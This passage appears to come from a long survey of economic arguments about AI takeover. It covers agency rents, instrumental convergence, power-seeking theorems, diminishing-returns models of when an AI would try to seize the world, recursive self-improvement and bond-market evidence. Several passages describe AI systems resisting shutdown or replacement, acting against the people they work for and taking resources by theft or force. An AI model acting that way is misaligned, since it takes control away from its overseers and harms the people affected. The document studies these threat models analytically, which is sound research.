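Hanson and Christiano also disagreed about agency rents. When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents, he said ordinary rents would be enough, because they would enrich a new group that might one day compete with humans, who have so far had no rivals. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Without conflict, humans would probably gain wealth from AI but lose some of their share of influence over the future.

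In the worked example, the agent keeps 5 of a total gain of 77, or about 6.5 percent. That share would hardly worry an employer, but an AI workforce that did most of the world's work, kept 6.5 percent of the proceeds and saved all of it could become very powerful. Agency models can estimate the agent's share but cannot predict what it will do with its savings, just as a model of whether a guard works or shirks would not cover the possibility that he buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer.

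In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson recalled being "kind of baffled" when Christiano denied that he was describing an agency problem, since Hanson had thought that was the whole point of the post. The remaining worry seemed to him to be about the redistribution of wealth. Any large social change can cause that, and he saw no reason to expect AI to cause more of it or a more sudden shift. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's original interpretation reasonable, because *What failure looks like* does suggest that people's lives will eventually get worse. They also mention the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection to the first half of Christiano's story, which is that people have relied on more measurable proxies and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, and life has improved.

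Rents still matter to Christiano's argument because, as he and Hanson agree, AI systems would not get rich without them. Hanson compares AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence, and expects that much of the wealth AI creates could likewise go to its owners. An AI may never receive a wage, but Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take its place. The rent would then be any computation the system manages to use for its own purposes. The system would also need a way to save, which it would have if it ran continuously and controlled an account. It may have no way to save if its operators switch it off after each task.

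### Models of AI agents since 2025

More recent work applies the economics of delegation to language models in much more detail, but it has not filled the gap that Carlier and Davidson found. Before Hanson's post, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already proposed, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, studying misaligned AI with the tools economists use for contracts that cannot cover every eventuality. Phelps and Ranson (2023) later tested models directly and found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly to who knew what, while the newer GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. The experiment therefore shows a conflict of interest but no simple tendency for it to worsen with capability.

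Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider systems in which one AI divides a job among several others. They note that the supervisor lacks information about each sub-agent, which works from its own limited window of text, has parameters that are very hard to interpret, and may reveal little or none of its reasoning. They also cite experiments in which models facing replacement acted against the people they worked for. They argue that such scheming is a form of agency loss (close to what Hanson calls agency failure) and that economists already have remedies, such as better monitoring and tests that screen out bad agents.

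This gives a specific meaning to "hidden information", which earlier writers on AI had mostly left abstract. But Rauba and colleagues work through a standard example. A mine owner cannot see whether a miner is working hard, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. A bonus for finding gold solves the problem. The owner knows both of the miner's options and the odds of a rich find under each, and reasons as well as the miner does.

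An undated tutorial, *AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem*, does vary the agent's capability. In its model, monitoring costs more and works less well as the agent becomes more capable, and incentives reach a limit if a capable agent has better alternatives. The worked example can show the second effect. If the agent could earn 9 elsewhere, the bonus would have to rise to 15 and expected pay to 12, although the agent's rent would be zero because it could do just as well by leaving. The tutorial's result supports the suspicion that smarter agents cost more, but other assumptions make them cheaper, as with the agent who found effort easy. The tutorial's agent also still chooses only between low and high effort, so the model cannot show what happens when a capable agent finds a third option.

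## Resource seeking and diminishing returns to wealth

Agency models don't specify what an AI would do with its earnings. Premise 3 of the takeover argument, instrumental convergence, is that more resources and power will help an AI achieve its final goals, whatever they are. Economic critics accept much of this, but they object that an AI could want more resources without wanting all of them, whatever it takes to get them.

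### From the rational economic agent to Bostrom

The premise itself draws heavily on economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. He argued first that goal-seeking systems will tend to model and improve themselves, and then that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, which score outcomes numerically. The second step relies on the expected utility theorem of microeconomics, which holds that an agent either acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function or can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return.

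Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person will pay 10 dollars for each move to a preferred city, three moves bring them back to where they started, 30 dollars poorer. In markets and natural selection, an inconsistency is a disadvantage only while someone is exploiting it. But Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to search its own design for all its inconsistencies and remove those that were easy enough to fix, bringing it ever closer to the rational agent of economics.

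The theorem requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent. An agent that wants one cup of tea and then nothing else can meet that requirement, as can an agent that hates risk. Omohundro therefore needed a further premise, that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. It could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Where others already hold the resources, he expects such systems to get them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

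In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned these drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He relied less than Omohundro on agents being perfectly consistent, pointing out that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs.

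Bostrom also anticipated and rejected the objection that an AI would stop acquiring resources once it had enough. He argued that advanced technology could turn matter and energy into nearly anything the AI valued, including more computation and stronger defences. People gather wealth far beyond their needs largely for social reasons such as status, but he called it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence with no society around it would settle for a modest amount.

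His broadest claims are about a superintelligence without serious rivals. He accepted that an agent might find expansion not worth the resources if it lacked the right technology or faced competitors of similar strength, and wrote that nobody yet fully understood how rivals would change his conclusions. Many economists, however, have in mind an AI surrounded by such competitors.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

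Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized part of this reasoning using Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a score. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes reward over time, with later rewards weighted by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient agent.

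"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay forever or move to a second state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

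The theorems are based on counting the reward functions that make each action optimal. Suppose a patient agent can go left, to a single final state, or right, to a choice of two. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the three states, and going right is best in four of them. If going right led to a choice of 999 final states, it would be best in 999 out of every 1,000 distributions. Being shut down is like the single state on the left, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If the rules of movement stay the same but arbitrary rewards replace the score, most reward functions still make it optimal for Pac-Man not to die immediately.

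The proofs require a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues say this is hard to satisfy in the results that hold for every discount factor. Their more widely applicable results are for an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. At the other extreme, an agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from having more options later. The theorems also assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can fully observe it, and that the agent's policy is exactly optimal, which trained systems rarely achieve in complicated settings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxed the optimality assumption, extending the results to many decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter.

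Neither the original theorems nor the extension gives the probability that a real AI will seek power, because "most reward functions" counts mathematical possibilities, and developers do not choose among these at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find a reward function that avoids harmful power-seeking. They also say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents, though they conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at others' expense. The Pac-Man maze has no owners or prices, so the example cannot show how an agent would behave where resources are owned.

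### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to Bostrom's step from the claim that resources would be useful to an AI to the claim that the AI will probably pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. One could answer that a superintelligence would find wealth much easier to get. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes a superintelligence's costs are low is already assuming something about its desires.

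He then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is to seize the world's resources. But he finds that over a series of choices, the agent will tend to favour options that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires in many situations, and to make choices that allow for more choices later. If it can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for later ones, it will probably wait, since it would stop only if it preferred today's prize to every later one.

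This resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive for survival. He imagines an agent that can either end the game alive or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to pull the trigger, because that leaves more possible choices ahead.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what an agent can care about. In Turner and colleagues' model, rewards depend only on the states the agent reaches. Gallow lets the agent also care about how it reaches them, so an AI calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to conquer anyone. That is a fair correction, but random desires are a poor guide to commercial AI. Firms train systems to produce results that someone will pay for, such as profits or working software, and money and computing power help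 with many of those. Other tasks give an AI little reason to accumulate anything. In Gallow's example, an AI that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to gather resources. Gallow notes that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, and he concludes that people need to study what future systems will want.

David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion with different arguments. His 2024 working paper argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, in which AI systems pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity even when they have other ways to achieve their goals. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes a thesis that strong.

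### The price of the means

Thompson imagines a misaligned AI that wants to make paperclips and therefore needs zinc, which belongs to humans. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Stealing is better for the AI than buying if people let the theft go, but worse if they punish it, and they will punish it only if doing so leaves them better off than accepting the loss. When the threat of punishment is credible, the AI buys the zinc, even though it doesn't care about the people selling it.

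Thompson concludes that an AI with any final goal will look for the least wasteful means to it, since waste leaves less for the goal. He suggests that "economizing" may therefore be a convergent subgoal, like survival or resource acquisition. Omohundro's earlier efficiency drive is similar. He expected AI systems to make every joule and atom count, and to divide resources among their parts so that an extra unit would be equally useful in any of them. An agent that reasons this way would also stop acquiring resources once the next unit was not worth what it took to get.

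Economising does not by itself favour lawful behaviour. In Thompson's model, the AI always steals if people would rather bear the theft than use resources to punish it. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as means without comparing the resources each would use up, and an economising AI would choose whichever used up the least. We can infer little from Premise 3 about whether an AI will seize resources unless we know how much it would lose by doing so, including the damage from a war and the loss of whatever humans would have produced.

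Bostrom expects resources in space to become much easier to acquire. Once an AI can build self-replicating space probes, it could colonise much of the universe by launching a single one, so even a small benefit from extra resources would justify expansion. He argues that impatience would not stop it, because an agent that cares little about resources it will receive in 100 million years also cares little about the resources it will spend on launching a probe then. But if resources in space are easy to acquire, the AI also has less reason to fight for those on Earth. A peaceful launch might give it nearly everything it wanted, unless humans controlled the launch sites or might later interfere.

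### Diminishing returns and the risk of losing

An AI could also decline to seize power because it already had most of what it valued. The first million dollars changes most people's lives more than the tenth does, and economists model this with a utility function that rises ever more slowly. If an agent values a share $x$ of the world's resources at $x^a$, every additional percent is worth the same when $a$ is 1. The smaller $a$ is, the faster the value of extra resources declines.

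Suppose that an attempt to seize everything succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing. The attempt is worth $p \times 1^a + (1-p) \times 0^a = p$. If the agent can lawfully have a share $s$ with certainty, it will be content with that share when

$$s^a \ge p, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s \ge p^{1/a}.$$

An agent with a 90 percent chance of success will keep the peace if it gets at least 90 percent of the world when $a = 1$, 81 percent when $a = 0.5$, and about 35 percent when $a = 0.1$. The table gives the smallest sufficient share for other chances of success.

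| Value of $a$ | 50% chance of success | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |

Diminishing returns make a large difference when seizure is risky and very little when it is nearly safe. At a 50 percent chance of success, the agent in the bottom row would accept a thousandth of the world instead of trying to seize all of it. At 99 percent it would require nine-tenths, because it still prefers more to less and the attempt is very unlikely to fail.

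Losses from fighting make an agent more willing to settle for a lawful share. If a takeover attempt uses up 5 percent of the value of owning everything, even an agent certain to win would accept a lawful share of $0.95^{1/a}$. That is 95 percent for $a = 1$ but only about 60 percent for $a = 0.1$, so a modest loss can greatly reduce the share that an agent would accept if it gains little from extra wealth.

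Sixty percent of the world is still far more than humans are likely to offer, and an AI with many competitors might expect much less. An agent with a lawful share of 1 percent will try to seize everything if its chance of success exceeds $0.01^a$. That threshold is 1 percent for $a = 1$, 10 percent for $a = 0.5$ and about 63 percent for $a = 0.1$. Diminishing returns can deter an AI from an attempt that is unlikely to succeed, but they would have to be very steep to make it content with a small share when it had a good chance of taking everything.

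### Goals without limit and the search for security

An AI's goals may not have diminishing returns. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may value the trillionth as much as the first, which makes $a$ equal to 1. People's declining interest in extra wealth is weak evidence about such a system, since it partly reflects human needs that the AI lacks. Firms might also train AIs to have linear preferences over money, because a company that places thousands of small bets mostly cares about the average result and would not want its trading system to pass up good bets out of caution. But preferences that are linear over small sums need not stay linear when the stakes are as large as the whole world.

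Bostrom argues that even a goal with a clear end point can lead an AI to accumulate resources endlessly. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no drawback that mattered to it.

That last condition lets an economist answer much of the worry. Suppose the AI already puts the chance that it has miscounted at one in a million, and expects its makers to melt down the paperclips if it tries to seize the world and fails. Seizing the world to get resources for more checks can raise its chance of having met its goal by at most one in a million, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in a million. The AI would therefore leave humans alone in almost any realistic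 contest, though it might not if conquest carried no risk and used no resources.

A greater difficulty is that a satisfied agent may still fear losing what it has. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, however few resources it needs to play. In the calculation above, the agent was certain to keep its lawful share. Let it instead keep that share with probability $q$, because its owners may switch it off, and suppose that a successful seizure would remove the danger. It is now content only if

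$$q s^a \ge p, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s \ge (p/q)^{1/a}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$, a 5 percent risk of losing its share raises the share the agent needs to prefer the lawful course from 35 percent of the world to about 58 percent. If the risk is 15 percent, no share is large enough, because the lawful course is more likely than an attempted seizure to leave the agent with nothing. The agent then has a reason to attack out of the same caution that kept it from gambling for more wealth. Steeply diminishing returns are therefore reassuring only if the AI can trust people not to take its share.

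It also would not be enough for most AI systems to be easily satisfied. If each of 100 independently designed systems has a 1 percent chance of having unlimited wants, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. Such a system would have more reason than the others to keep saving and expanding, so it might soon become more powerful than average. It would still have to defeat the other 99, which might fight to protect what they had. The systems may also not be independent. If most are copies of a few models, they may all be easily satisfied, or one training mistake could give unlimited wants to a large part of the AI population.

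## Returns to intelligence and the chance of a single winner

An AI with unlimited wants could overpower the systems around it only if it got far ahead of them. In 2008, Hanson began debating how likely that is with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a blog they shared. The institute later published their posts and a transcript of a 2011 live debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that nobody can catch up. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and Yudkowsky above 10 percent.

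### Why Hanson expects no runaway project

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that wants investors. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe the same story about an AI.

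The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. His tools had not made his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

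Hanson thinks research on innovation supports this, since it finds that most value comes from many small improvements. The largest changes in growth that he knows of came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and each spread its gains more equally than the last. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he explains that humans displaced rival species because separate species cannot easily share innovations, whereas most of the world has gained from even the biggest inventions since. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson calls them a "useful, if weak" guide.

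He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small when firms buy inputs from each other, when information leaks, and when shared standards let rivals use what they learn. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, which he thought mattered more.

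### Yudkowsky and the returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had improved too small a part of his team's work. If a tool makes a team 50 percent better at a task that accounts for 5 percent of its performance, the team improves by 2.5 percent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If that task accounts for half of its performance, the team improves by 25 percent. Most of the work of invention took place in the brains of Engelbart's team, which their tools could not redesign, whereas an AI doing AI research could redesign itself. Yudkowsky argued that economic history cannot show what would happen then, because human brains stayed much the same throughout it.

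Hanson replied that growth economics already includes many loops of this kind. A larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport lets industries work at a larger scale. None of them has led to one party taking over the world. He granted that AIs able to redesign themselves would be a new factor, but argued that dozens of new factors had come and gone without a sudden jump in growth. He also preferred concepts that researchers had tested on other problems to ones that Yudkowsky had invented for this one.

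Yudkowsky (2013) replied to the demand for something closer to economics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he defined the quantity at issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its ability to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The return is the extra ability it gains, which it can then use in the same way.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and $k$ is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction grows if $k$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Self-improvement would likewise die out in an AI whose ability rose only with the logarithm of its effort. With $k$ slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up the world economy, roughly the view Yudkowsky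 attributed to Hanson. With $k$ far above 1, the first AI to reach that point would leave everyone else behind.

Delay in the feedback also affects the speed of growth. The Chicago reactor had a $k$ of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same $k$ from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on existing servers, has a short delay, while one that has to wait for new chip factories has a long one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the outcome as depending jointly on the strength of the feedback, the rising difficulty of further progress and the delay.

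Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving intelligence does not seem to have become drastically harder. He acknowledged that natural selection may have come to favour brains more strongly, which would account for some of the speed. Hanson attributed the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which let people accumulate insights that had previously been lost when individuals died. If he is right, humans gained their advantage by sharing knowledge, which offers little support for the idea that a lone mind could outgrow everyone else.

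### When improvement speeds up and when it fades

A group of nine economists has since written the feedback condition down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, $A$. If $A$ doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. A simple version of their growth equation is

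$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = s + ab.$$

Here $c$ is a constant that reflects inputs from outside the loop, such as staff and chips. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when $A$ rises by 1 percent and those inputs stay fixed. It combines two effects. The first, $s$, is how much easier or harder past discoveries make it to find the next one. The second is that better algorithms make AI more capable (by $a$ percent for each 1 percent rise in $A$), and more capable AI speeds up research (by $b$ percent for each 1 percent rise in capability).

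Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the rest go as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

With $\varepsilon$ below 1, progress slows down even when AI helps with research, unless people keep adding staff and chips. So even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion, because that also depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. If $\varepsilon$ stayed at 1.5, $A$ would become infinite after about 41 months. That cannot happen, so $\varepsilon$ must fall at some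 point, and much of the dispute is about how soon.

A scarce input can make $\varepsilon$ fall early. Suppose researchers spend 80 percent of their time thinking and 20 percent waiting for experiments. AI speeds up the thinking in proportion to $A$, but the number of chips for experiments is fixed. If $s$ is 0.4, $\varepsilon$ starts at 1.2 and progress accelerates. But as thinking gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the time, as the human reviewer did in the example from Gwern's argument. $\varepsilon$ falls to 1 when $A$ has risen 2.7-fold and to about 0.7 when $A$ has risen tenfold. The growth rate peaks only 11 percent above its starting level, then declines.

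Experiments are a large input to AI research today. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of models. No one knows how well extra thinking can replace experiments, and the one attempt they cite to measure it was inconclusive. Training may be another bottleneck. Much past progress in algorithms has helped mainly at large scale, so even a much better method might do little until someone had the data centres to use it.

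A better AI earns more money, which its owner can spend on chips to relieve such shortages. That loop also favours a leader, but it is slower than rewriting software and depends on suppliers who also sell to the leader's rivals.

### Knowledge scattered across the economy

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, gave a more general reason in 1945 to doubt that one mind could outdo a whole economy. Much useful knowledge is specific to a time and place, such as which machine is about to break or which supplier has stock to spare. The people who have it often cannot put it in a report, so a central planner can never collect it. Prices let others act on it without having it themselves. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users buy less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

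Hanson's view of AI has much in common with what Hayek wrote about socialist planning. Hanson expects the abilities of superintelligent systems to come mainly from computing power and a huge stock of specific knowledge, and little from clever general design. He cites the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who concluded from his own learning program that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. On this view, a small project with a brilliant design would still lack what everyone else knew. A post on the economics blog Econlib agrees with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually, and adds that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does.

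The argument from scattered knowledge is stronger against an AI that wants to plan the economy than against one that wants to seize it. Generals have taken over countries without knowing how to run their factories. An AI that took power could leave markets in place and buy what it needed at market prices. Knowledge is also scattered partly because of human limits. A person can be in only one place and needs years to pass on what they know, while an AI could run copies of itself in many places and might pool what they learned.

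Pooling also has drawbacks. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a large machine intelligence cannot move information within itself fast enough and has to split into parts with local goals. He thought this unlikely, because human brains and insect colonies don't seem to break up into warring parts.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a version of the worry that fits current AI better. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. An AI may improve quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as optimising code, but slowly where progress needs data from the outside world. A developer could then have a runaway lead in narrow capabilities without a comparable lead in broad ones. In that case, Hanson's picture would be right about most of the economy, but it would be less comforting if the narrow lead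 extended to breaking into computers.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the data they use, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so that a given percentage increase in effort eventually yields the same percentage increase in efficiency. AI progress then sustains its own acceleration only if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort, which requires each extra point on the index to make research about 15 percent more productive.

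They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding assistants had no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9 percent per point, compounded. At this rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to be nearly twelve times as productive.

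The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation uses threefold annual growth in efficiency, but they also list an estimate that it has been growing tenfold. Changing that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. The fourfold gain is probably too high, though. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a twofold gain would come to only 4 percent a point. Two of the economists call the calibration very loose in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

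The laboratories' own measures are mostly rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August.

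Lines of code and spending are inputs to research, and they can rise much faster than discoveries do. AI agents have been less impressive in tests of what they can discover by themselves. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR then gave six AI models up to 10,000 dollars each to improve an already highly tuned version, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. If agents continue to run out of easy improvements, the loop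 of AI improving AI will weaken each time it starts.

### How a small lead could grow

Even a strong loop produces a single winner only if the leader's rivals cannot keep up. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, both follow the growth equation, and neither learns from the other. If the first doubling takes a year and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the leader is always 19 percent ahead in efficiency. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the lead shrinks to about 4 percent within ten years. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, the lead starts at about 15 percent and then grows. Three months before the equation breaks down, the leader is four times as efficient as its rival, and one month before, it is sixteen times as efficient.

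Yudkowsky wrote that a lead of seven days might grow into a technological gulf. He expected one project to win mainly because he expected high returns to intelligence. With high enough returns, he argued, secrecy and the number of competitors hardly matter, since no rival is likely to make the same discovery in the few moments before the leader uses it. He partly conceded Hanson's point about sharing, however. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared ideas, and this made him take a world of many competing AIs more seriously.

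If leaks let the follower copy each advance within a month, it would never be more than a month behind, and it would fall hopelessly behind only if the leader made its decisive gains within that month. But a developer whose AI speeds up its own research has more reason to keep the AI to itself, which would slow the copying that Hanson relies on.

According to their figures, Anthropic and OpenAI came to rely on AI research assistants within a few months of each other. Hanson would expect this, but it is weak evidence about the size of the gap between them, because companies can adopt the same practice at the same time and get very different results. With the loop at its estimated strength, progress still depends heavily on staff and chips, which several firms can buy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress began to sustain its own acceleration, even small differences in technical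 skill could lead to large differences in power. Even a spurt that faded after a year might be long enough for an AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it.

Humans could be in danger even without a single winner. In Yudkowsky's scenario, many AIs trade improvements with each other, but people cannot install these improvements in their own brains, so they fall behind all the AIs. The danger to people would be greater if the AIs formed an alliance.

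### What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if investors expected either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be far richer in 30 years have little reason to save for then, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Both would rather spend now, so lenders would demand higher interest. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

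How much rates should rise depends on how likely investors think such an outcome is. Suppose that with probability $q$ an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to its owner in $T$ years, because the owner is either dead or enormously rich. A bond that pays out then loses a share $q$ of its value today, which raises its yearly yield by

$$-\frac{\ln(1-q)}{T}.$$

Over 30 years, a 90 percent probability adds 7.7 percentage points to interest rates, and a 50 percent probability adds 2.3. A 10 percent probability adds only 0.35, which would be hard to distinguish from other influences on rates. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not think radical change is nearly certain, but they are compatible with a risk as large as Carlsmith estimates.

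The argument also assumes that investors have thought about AI and would act on their beliefs. Readers commenting on *AGI and the EMH*, a copy of the post on LessWrong, disputed whether markets had considered AI at all and whether a trader who knew better could profit. A trader who expects rapid growth can bet against long-term bonds and profit when other investors come to agree. One who expects extinction can borrow cheaply and enjoy the money, but gets no payout if extinction happens, so there is less pressure on the market to correct a mistake about extinction. Other critics doubt that people who feared the end of the world would spend heavily, since they might prefer to plan for surviving.

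Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The kind of growth matters. If AI mostly produced more of the goods people already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them, but if it brought expensive treatments that added decades of healthy life, they might want to save more.

People might also save to own a share of the AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households whose wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much AI labour they will control. They accept lower returns on productive capital in order to control more of that labour later. Even so, one-year interest rates in his main scenarios rise to 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. On his account, rates could rise well before the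 technology arrives. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) looks for the effects of expectations about transformative AI in long-term assets with no direct connection to AI, including US Treasury bonds.

We could learn little about premise 4 from even a clear signal in the bond market. Interest rates would rise whether investors expected one AI to kill everyone or a thousand competing firms to make everyone rich.

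## An AI's difficulty in controlling the AIs it creates

Models of runaway self-improvement usually assume that an AI able to build a stronger AI would do so. Joshua Gans thinks a misaligned AI might not, because it could not be sure of controlling what it built. Gans (2017) turned this idea into an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. Gans's 2018 working paper of the same title has the same assumptions and results, and the journal *AI & Society* published Gans's article in 2026.

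Gans trusts the economics of delegation less than Hanson does. He thinks its tools are too imperfect to rule out large losses, so the only sure protection against a powerful agent is never to give it the job. He argues that a superintelligent AI would recognize this too.

### The jungle economy

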